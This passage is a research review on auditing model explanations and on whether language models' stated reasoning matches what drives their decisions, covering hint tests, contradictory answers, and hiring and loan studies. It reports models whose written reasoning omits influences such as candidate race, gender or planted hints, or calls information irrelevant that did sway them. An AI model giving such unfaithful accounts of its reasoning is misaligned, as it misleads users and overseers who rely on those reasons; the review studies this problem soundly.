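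Passing the check is also only a minimum requirement. In the earlier example, the rule "residents of district A are approved" covers more than half the population, so a modest sample would confirm that it is true, but the 50-point gap would remain.

### Choosing the questions

An auditor who can choose the inputs may need far fewer of them. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) asked whether explanations help such an auditor find out if changing one feature, such as sex, ever changes a decision. In the simplest approach, which uses no explanations, the auditor submits random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature until a pair gets different decisions. If 1% of pairs would get different decisions, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding one.

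Counterfactual explanations reduce this to one query if the model is linear. The nearest input with the opposite decision differs from the original in proportion to the model's weights. For a lender that scores applicants by 3 × income + savings, the smallest change that reverses a rejection raises income by three units for every unit it adds to savings. If the change doesn't alter ethnicity, the model's weight on ethnicity is zero.

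Other explanations, such as anchors, help less reliably. An anchor is a region around an input in which the decision stays the same, and in the worst case it adds no information beyond the decision itself. But with typical anchors on the Adult data, Yadav and colleagues learned the weights of a linear model more accurately with fewer than half as many queries.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no questions that leads to the decision. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes in the tree, but the average over 1,000 runs was much lower. These trees had up to 15 levels:

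| Data and feature | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

The method stops when the feature appears on a path. This can occasionally cause a false alarm, because both branches below a node may lead to the same decision. Random testing, by contrast, stops only after a decision has changed.

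These results are encouraging for small models of a known type, but a deep network has no single set of weights or decision path for an explanation to reveal. The test also covers only one kind of discrimination. The district model would pass a test for ethnicity because it never uses ethnicity as an input. An auditor would have to suspect the district, test for its use, and then find out who lives there.

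Yadav and colleagues assume that the provider answers truthfully. If all the answers came from a model other than the one being audited, the auditor could not tell, so they suggest that a trusted third party might hold the model and answer the queries. If only the explanations might be false, the auditor can check them, but this may take more samples than the explanations save. Checking an anchor to within 1% takes on the order of 10,000 samples, while searching directly for an effect that occurs in 1% of pairs takes on the order of 100. When a false explanation is likely, they recommend ignoring the explanations and testing the decisions.

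### Comparing decisions with known outcomes

Even a model's decisions can mislead an auditor if the provider gives the auditor different answers from those it gives users. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied whether an auditor can detect this using a dataset with known correct answers. The test uses decisions instead of explanations, and it relies on answers often becoming less accurate when they are altered to look fair.

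In an audit of 500 people from each of two groups, closing a 20-point parity gap means changing at least 100 of the 1,000 answers. If most of those answers were correct, changing them raises the error rate by up to 10 points. An auditor who knows that good models have a 5% error rate would notice a rate of 14%, but the same increase could look normal if error rates for unaltered models range from 10 to 20%.

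Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compared employment predictions between racial groups, using census records, and predictions from celebrity photographs between men and women. Depending on the task, a provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. The researchers then set the alarm threshold using the most accurate model they could train and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. For the easy task of recognising a smile, the gap that could escape detection shrank to zero. For the other three combinations of model and task they show, some of the gap could always escape detection.

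The auditor has to keep the data private, so a public benchmark is unsuitable. A provider that knows exactly what the auditor expects can always give answers that appear both fair and honest. The right answers may also be of little help when they show no disparity, because the chance of detecting altered answers is then zero under the assumptions of the paper's main theorem.

### Detecting selectively chosen counterfactuals

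A provider can also mislead by choosing among explanations that are all true. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a woman whose lender tells her that she would have got a loan if she had €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is correct, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. The lender had said it prefers explanations with fewer changes, so it should have given her the explanation about gender. The paper defines a counterfactual as cherry-picked if the provider's own procedure and ranking rule would have ranked another one first.

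An auditor who has the model, code, random seeds and ranking rule can rerun the procedure. Hinns and colleagues did this for a lender that avoided mentioning sex, marital status or family relationship. When the stated rule was to choose the smallest overall change, the auditor found that some explanations were not the best available. When the rule was to change the fewest features, many counterfactuals tied for first place, so the first ten cases revealed nothing, but eight of the first 100 explanations were worse than an available alternative. Even if every explanation matched, the audit would show only that the stated procedure could have produced them, since the provider may have tried other procedures without reporting them.

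If the auditor does not know the random seeds, ordinary variation between runs can hide the selection. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, each over the same 500 people. In every pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. The restricted run needed fewer changes on average in 25 pairs, even though it had fewer features to change, because the search stops at the first solution it finds. Standard quality scores are therefore poor evidence of selection, and an auditor who has only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting it.

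Hinns and colleagues recommend removing the provider's freedom to choose which explanation to give. An industry such as banking could agree in advance on the search method, the ranking rule, the permitted changes and the random seeds. An auditor with access to the model can also test input features more directly, for example by changing only the recorded sex in each refused application and counting how many decisions change. This test would have exposed the lender in the example without relying on any explanation the lender chose.

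### Proof that an explanation follows the declared procedure

Providers often refuse to hand over a model because it is a trade secret. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove this objection. They are a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the secret information behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. With each decision, it supplies a proof that the model with those weights produced the decision and that the declared method produced the explanation. Anyone can check the proof, and a provider that used a different model or method could not feasibly create a valid one.

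Yadav and colleagues mentioned such proofs as future work. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) have since developed versions of LIME that suit these proofs, and tested those versions on neural networks and random forests. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe two related systems, FairProof and Confidential-PROFITT, which apply cryptography to fairness audits. They consider this approach intrusive and technically restrictive, and say it has not yet been adopted.

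The provider has to cooperate, and the proof has to cover the random seed and every setting of the explanation method, or the provider could still choose among several valid explanations. Users also need a way to confirm that the decisions they receive came from the sealed model, because the provider could otherwise seal one model and use another.

A valid proof shows that the provider followed the procedure, but the procedure may be unfaithful. If LIME misrepresents the model for an applicant, the proof certifies that LIME produced the misleading result. A regulator would therefore need to test the method before providers commit to it, and would still need to know applicants' group membership to find a disparity like the one in the district example.

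## Tests of the reasons that language models state

A language model that screens job applicants or assesses loan applications can write reasons for its decisions. Unlike attributions, these reasons are not calculated with a formula, and nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the decision.

Reasons that a language model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer, because the model generates text piece by piece, computing each piece from everything before it. Many models write their reasoning first, as a "chain of thought". This reasoning can influence the answer, but so can the rest of the input, either directly or by influencing the reasoning.

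### Changing one detail of the question

Most tests of stated reasons change one detail of the input and record whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention that detail.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a compassionate, highly intelligent man of 54, and the other was a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never sex. One explanation counted the older candidate's experience in her favour, although the model had rarely chosen the man with the same experience.

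The example follows a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, one of the first to document the problem. They used questions from a test for stereotypes, in which a model has to choose between two people without enough information. They added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing, so that the model had something harmless to cite. The models often gave the stereotyped answer and justified it with the weak evidence, without mentioning the stereotyped characteristic that had influenced the choice.

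### Comparing influence with mentions

Turpin and colleagues looked for one kind of omission that they expected. Matton and colleagues developed a score that covers every concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages or sexes. They measure a concept's influence by how much the model's answers change when the concept's value changes from *c* to another value *c′*:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb C'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathbb C'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr).$$

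Here $\mathbb C'$ is the set of alternative values, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same. In the nurse example, the split between the candidates went from 26–74 to 70–30, so the influence of sex was

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74}\approx 0.42.$$

The second measurement is the share of explanations that give the concept as a reason. For sex, this share was zero. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two measurements across all the concepts in the question.

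Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the concepts and rewrite the questions. They tested three models on 30 stereotype questions and 30 medical exam questions, with 50 answers to each version. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
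| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to support a ranking of the models. A model can also score high even when its explanations omit something important. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. For GPT-3.5, the men's tasks had an influence of 0.37 and their wealth 0.28. Its explanations cited wealth only 2% of the time, but the model still scored 0.72 because they always cited the tasks, the most influential concept.

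All three models almost always declined to choose between the two men. The GPT models' explanations cited the ambiguity of the question, but when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help. That information had therefore contributed to the refusals, probably because developers train models to avoid answers that could be prejudiced. Leaving wealth out of an explanation for refusing is less worrying than concealing a prejudiced choice, but the score does not distinguish between the two.

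In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than any other concept, with an influence of 0.32. The model's explanations never mentioned her mental state but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an influence of 0.07. A doctor who relied on these explanations would check the wrong evidence.

### Planted hints and reversed questions

Another common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning does not mention the hint, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used such hints in a 2025 study of reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports that Chen and colleagues considered written reasoning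 valuable for monitoring a model but insufficient on its own. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three small models. In every combination of model, hint and dataset, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.

Few users plant hints, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", ten times each. The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair. When asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 99% of trials, reasoning correctly from their hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat lies south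 of the river, it wrongly answered no in 63% of trials. In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. They estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so differences between the lowest rates mean little.

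A contradiction does not prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. The order of the names could affect which facts the model recalls, and the reasoning might then correctly report the facts the model used. For the typical model, the facts changed but the argument did not in about half of the flagged pairs, so this explanation remains possible there. In another 18%, only the argument changed, which is harder to attribute to recall.

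The same study found unacknowledged gaps in correct solutions to university competition problems. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every exponent for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one example with exponent 2, which failed, and then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out all exponents of 2 or more. The model judged this step invalid when shown it in a separate conversation. Reasoning models left such gaps less often than other models from the same developers.

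### Whether an omission makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test does not distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. A few sentences cannot list everything that influenced a large network's answer, so reasoning that leaves out the hint may still describe part of how the model reached its answer.

To show this, they applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. The first replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one setting it changed 60% of the time. The second trains the model to unlearn a single step of the reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the explanations in every setting contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. The written reasoning was therefore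 often connected to the answer.

However, reasoning can influence an answer and still omit the original cause. A professor's hint might lead the model to write a one-sided argument for B, and the argument might then lead it to answer B. Zaman and Srivastava report that part of the hint's effect passed through reasoning that never mentioned it. Someone who read only the argument would not know that, without the hint, the model would have argued for another answer.

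They also generated 128 responses to each question. For the Gemma model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor rose to almost 90%, which they take as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. But suppose each response mentions the hint with a probability of only 13%. The chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is then

$$1-0.87^{16}\approx 0.89.$$

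A model that omits the hint 87% of the time could therefore produce this result, and users normally see only one response. Extra responses made little difference for hints that were in the question's metadata or marked with black squares.

How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A loan refusal letter that cites high debt may give a true reason, which the applicant can use to improve the next application. If the applicant's sex also affected the decision, the same letter would mislead someone trying to find out whether the lender discriminates.

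### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide which applicants to interview. They put names associated with Black or White men or women on the same résumés, and instructed the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, interview rates hardly differed between groups. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for the open model Mistral Small. When the details were Meta's, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. Asking these commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates.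 Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning did not acknowledge these characteristics for any of the 63, even though this model had been trained to reason before answering.

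They had more success changing the list of numbers, *v*, that represents each piece of text at each layer of the model. For race and for gender, the researchers found the direction *u* in which the average lists for two groups differ, and the midpoint *b* between the groups along that direction. For each direction, they then replaced *v* with

$$v'=v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)u,$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of *v* along *u*. If one group averages 4 and the other averages 2, for example, *b* is 3, and the edit moves every candidate to 3 without changing anything at right angles to that direction.

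The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points out of 100 for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The edit also worked when the researchers removed the names and signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network. They computed the directions from a separate set of invented cases, so the edit's success suggests that the models were using a general representation of race. However, the evidence about omissions comes from commercial models, which outsiders cannot edit in this way.

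### Searching for factors that the reasoning omits

Karvonen and Marks knew which characteristics to test, while Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. A language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might matter. It then writes two versions of each of many applications, one with more of the factor and one with less, and the model under test decides on both. The researchers report a factor if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the two decisions differ.

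They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. Besides effects of gender and ethnicity, which again favoured women and minorities, they found several factors that nobody had listed in advance. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when the application suggested good English, and 4.4 points higher when its tone was formal. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, invited Spanish speakers to interview more often, although the job did not require Spanish. Some of these factors may be legitimate, and the user of the search has to judge which ones are.

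In one loan case, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decisions differed.

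That percentage overstates the unfaithfulness, because any change of wording can change the decision in a borderline case. The reported effect and significance level imply about 350 differing decisions, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 had nothing to do with religion, about as many of the 220 probably didn't either. Religion would then have decided about 90 cases, and faithful reasoning would have cited it in only 26% of the 350. The observed 12.4% is still less than half of that, but a fixed limit of 30% could flag even a model that always gave its real reasons.

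The method can also miss unfaithful reasoning, because it counts a factor as cited even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did, and Arcuschin and colleagues call it the most transparent. But in loan decisions, it described this information as irrelevant. If the information did affect a decision, that statement was false, and arguably more misleading than not mentioning the information at all.

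### What else a name changes

A name can suggest class, age or nationality as well as race, and a college can suggest prestige, so a difference in interview rates does not prove that race caused it. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model check their edits for unintended changes. This check removed 42% of the suggested factors, but they acknowledge that some confounded edits may have passed.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) states each candidate's characteristics openly, alongside quantified qualifications, instead of using names. Its models also favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. But a model may respond differently to an openly stated characteristic than to a name, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) warns that conclusions about bias depend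 on the cue.

The objection is weaker against tests of stated reasons. If changing only the name reverses a decision, and the stated reasoning mentions neither the name nor anything it might suggest, the reasoning omits a cause of the decision, whether the model responded to race, class or spelling.

### Justifications for different groups

Even when two applicants get the same decision, a model may justify it more fully to one of them. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested this with 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. The prompts in each pair differed only in a demographic cue, usually the person's name. Each prompt stated a decision for five models to justify. Veldanda compared the justifications by length, number of distinct reasons, tone, vocabulary, reading difficulty and frequency of cautious words such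 as "might".

Another measure is meant to stand in for faithfulness. The model writes a second justification, $e_{\neg d}$, for the opposite decision about the same person, and the score is

$$\mathrm{EFP}=1-\cos\bigl(\mathrm{embed}(e_d),\,\mathrm{embed}(e_{\neg d})\bigr),$$

where $e_d$ is the original justification and "embed" turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The score is near zero if the two justifications are almost alike. It uses only the model's text, so Veldanda describes it as a black-box proxy and not as a validated measure of faithfulness. There is a further difficulty, because the prompt fixes the decision. The model is justifying a decision it did not make, so there is no computation behind the decision for the justification to match.

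Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures, but these tests used the absolute difference within each pair. This is never negative, so almost any variation between texts makes the average significantly greater than zero. Two names from the same group might have produced differences just as large, but the study does not include this comparison.

The signed differences are more informative. Veldanda reports 25 of them, of which only four were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Justifications for women were 17 words longer than those for men and contained more reasons. Justifications for Muslims contained fewer reasons than those for Christians and were slightly harder to read, but this comparison used only eight scenarios.

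Instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, cut the gap in the faithfulness proxy by 78 to 95%. These instructions did not significantly reduce differences in length or tone. Veldanda points out that the proxy would also improve if the model gave everyone the same generic explanation.

### Predicting what an edit will do

An explanation that correctly identifies what caused a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model will do when the input changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to real conversations instead of prompts with planted hints. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program, and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range of numbers that a function returns. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to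 "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the error, so the original names had apparently caused it.

The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, collected thousands of such cases. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit would change another model's behaviour. For some predictions, it could use one of three tools that translate a model's internal state into words or recognisable features. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Knowing what a model represents is therefore not enough to know why it behaved as it did.

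Most of these experiments used models that did not write out their reasoning. When Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, they found that the causes of many behaviours were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, and that in some cases the reasoning was unfaithful.

They also trained models to answer questions about themselves, such as whether renaming the inputs would have changed their description of the program. After training, the models predicted the effects of edits much better, including on conversations from a different source and on planted hints they had not seen in training. Earlier training on hints had transferred poorly. In a study they cite by Hase and Potts, one method gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general questions.

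A yes-or-no prediction helps only someone who already suspects a particular cause, and anyone with access to the model could test that cause directly by making the edit. An open-ended explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test, but training models to write such explanations gave weaker and mixed results.

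## Experiments with people who decide with explanations

Most people who receive an explanation need to decide whether to follow a model's advice about a patient, a loan or a job applicant, rather than predict what the model will do next. Experiments can show whether explanations help people accept good advice, reject bad advice and treat groups fairly.

### Appropriate reliance

Reliance is appropriate when people follow a model that is right and override one that is wrong. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, therefore sort decisions into four kinds. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them, and a user without explanations responds like this:

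| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User follows the advice | 72 | 12 |
| User overrides the advice | 8 | 8 |

The user decides 72 + 8 = 80 cases correctly. Suppose explanations make all the advice more persuasive, so the user follows 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 81%, although the user now catches five of the model's errors instead of eight. If the model were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 65% to 60%.

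Higher accuracy may therefore mean only that people followed a good model more often. An experiment can test whether explanations help people reject bad advice only if some of the advice is bad. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so its result applies only to the left column of the table.

Users can also rely on a model more for one group of people than for another. If all eight errors that the user catches are in predictions about men, women get no benefit from the user's judgement.

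### Clinicians advised by a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested both good and bad advice on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

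Clinicians assessed two patients without a model and six with one. For three of the six, they used a standard model, and for the other three, a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap of the X-ray with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

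Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist. Without a model it was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each kind of advice, in percentage points:

| Advice | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
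| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With three diagnoses to judge per patient, a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake for every three patients. Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be zero or slightly harmful. Even at the top of the interval, heatmaps would recover only about two thirds of the loss.

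For patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, so they were not obviously misleading. Dai and colleagues had imagined doctors who stop relying on a model when its explanation highlights an irrelevant feature, but on average that hardly happened here. To recognise the problem, a clinician would have had to realise that bone density reveals age, and then guess that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself.

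Heatmaps may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

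### False explanations in a familiar format

Comparing people who see an explanation with people who see none cannot show whether faithfulness matters, because any extra display might change how people decide. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations that contained no information about the model could produce about as much trust as real ones.

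A better test keeps the explanation's format but makes its content false. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test with ten cases. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the model's suggested dose, and finally saw the dose with an explanation. The researchers had randomly shuffled the features and their contributions without telling the clinicians.

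Ten cases is a small sample, and the shuffling changed the explanations' plausibility as well as their faithfulness. Experts had checked that none of the false items matched even a rare but plausible clinical situation, so a clinician could have rejected these explanations on medical grounds without knowing anything about the model. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, like the one given to the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, are more dangerous. Testing their effect requires true and false explanations that look equally sensible to a doctor.

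### Which explanations make a model look unfair

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers in the US to judge the fairness of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers trained one version of the model on the original records and another on records they had altered to reduce racial bias. The weight on being African American was 0.177 in the first version and −0.036 in the second, while accuracy stayed at about 67%.

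Each worker saw one version of the model and one of four styles of explanation:

- the weight of every feature in the model;
- the share of past defendants with each characteristic who had the predicted outcome;
- the changes to this defendant's features that would reverse the prediction;
- the outcomes of the most similar past defendants.

The first two styles describe the model or its data in general, and the last two concern the individual defendant. Every worker judged six defendants, including two for whom changing the recorded race would have reversed the original model's prediction. The workers first made their own prediction, then saw the model's prediction and explanation and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

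Workers rated the original model as less fair than the corrected one. They also gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race, a very clear effect (F = 103, where F compares the variation due to a factor with the remaining variation). Explanations about the individual exposed these cases better, as ratings dropped significantly more when workers saw which changes would reverse the prediction than when they saw the model's weights (F = 5.1, *p* = 0.02).

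However, telling workers that a defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been white lowered fairness ratings only among those who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third thought it fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the corrected one. This result is tentative because each combination of model and explanation style had only about 20 workers, of whom about seven would have been in that third, and because Dodge and colleagues found the pattern after trying several statistical models.

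*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of this research, also reports that perceived fairness depends on context. In one study it covers, explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a distribution was unequal, and raised it when they helped people see that it was equal. That response is desirable, but fairness ratings do not show what people would do with a model's advice, and the workers in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues never made a final decision.

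### The same advice with different reasons

Schoeffer and colleagues measured both ratings and decisions. They asked 600 people recruited online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, and paid them a small amount for every correct answer. A model gave everyone the same recommendations. One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlighted words relevant to the task, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife".

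The highlighted words came from two real models that had separate vocabularies and agreed on all 14 biographies. Six recommendations were wrong, and all six followed a stereotype by labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

| | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

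The differences in accuracy are not significant, and someone who always followed the model would have scored 57.1%. But the explanations changed which advice people rejected. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people who saw gendered words overrode the model's recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw task-relevant words. They overrode more of both the correct and the wrong recommendations.

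These overrides still made the errors more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered words, the gap was 9.7 points, partly because participants mistook more male professors for teachers. With task-relevant words, the gap grew because mistakes about male professors fell much more than those about female professors.

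The group that considered the model fairer therefore made less fair decisions. Both groups received the same recommendations, so the model's outcomes were equally fair in both cases. The ratings reflected which words the participants saw. Participants who gave the lowest rating overrode 52% of recommendations and those who gave the highest overrode 31%, but the ratio of helpful to harmful overrides was about the same at every rating.

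The smaller gap also depended on the choice of biographies. All the model's errors on them followed the stereotype, so a habit of deciding against the stereotype was bound to make the errors more equal. If the model had instead mistaken female teachers for professors, the same habit could have widened the gap.

Both explanations were faithful, since the models were simple linear ones. If the researchers had swapped the highlighted words between the two models, both explanations would have been unfaithful. But the participants would have seen the same advice with the same words, and would have had no reason to decide differently because they had no way to check whether the explanations were faithful.

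### When a college reveals gender

Many of the gendered words in the biographies were easy to recognise. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested a less obvious proxy for gender, the applicant's college. Its 350 online participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loan records came from a real lending website, but the researchers added each applicant's gender or college so that women repaid less often in the data. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, and others saw a college, which could be a women's college.

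The model recommended three of every five men and two of every five women, so women's acceptance rate was 67% of men's. Participants judged ten applicants with or without an explanation, which showed how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant. They then learned that the model had failed a common legal test, under which women's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of men's. Some of those who saw applicants' colleges also learned which colleges were linked to women. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

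The table shows the effects on how fair participants considered the model, on the percentage of women they accepted and on the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates. "Disclosures" means both pieces of information. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| What changed | Fairness rating | Women accepted (points) | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender shown: explanations added | −0.89* | −13* | −0.13* |
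| College shown: explanations added | +0.11 | −7* | −0.10* |
| College shown: disclosures without explanations | −0.42* | +8 | +0.06 |
| College shown: disclosures with explanations | −0.66* | +10* | +0.16* |

When the explanation showed that gender counted against women, participants recognised the model as less fair but accepted fewer women. When the bias worked through colleges, they did not notice it and also accepted fewer women. Their comments suggest that this was because some participants treated a negative bar next to a women's college as evidence that the college was bad. Even after the disclosure, one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

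Disclosures combined with explanations made decisions about the college group more equal, but people who received both did not decide significantly more equally than people who received neither. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations. They may also have worked partly by telling participants what the researchers hoped to see. This is hard to rule out because every participant received some disclosure, and no group simply judged ten more applicants without one.

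Explanations raised accuracy by 4 points when participants saw gender and 2 points when they saw colleges. This is partly because women were less likely to repay in the invented data, so copying the model's bias would by itself raise a participant's accuracy.

### Why ratings and decisions can move apart

People tend to rate a model's fairness by whether it appears to use a feature it should not, such as gender. But the fairness of their own decisions depends on which of the model's recommendations they override, and an explanation that mentions gender does not show which recommendations are wrong.

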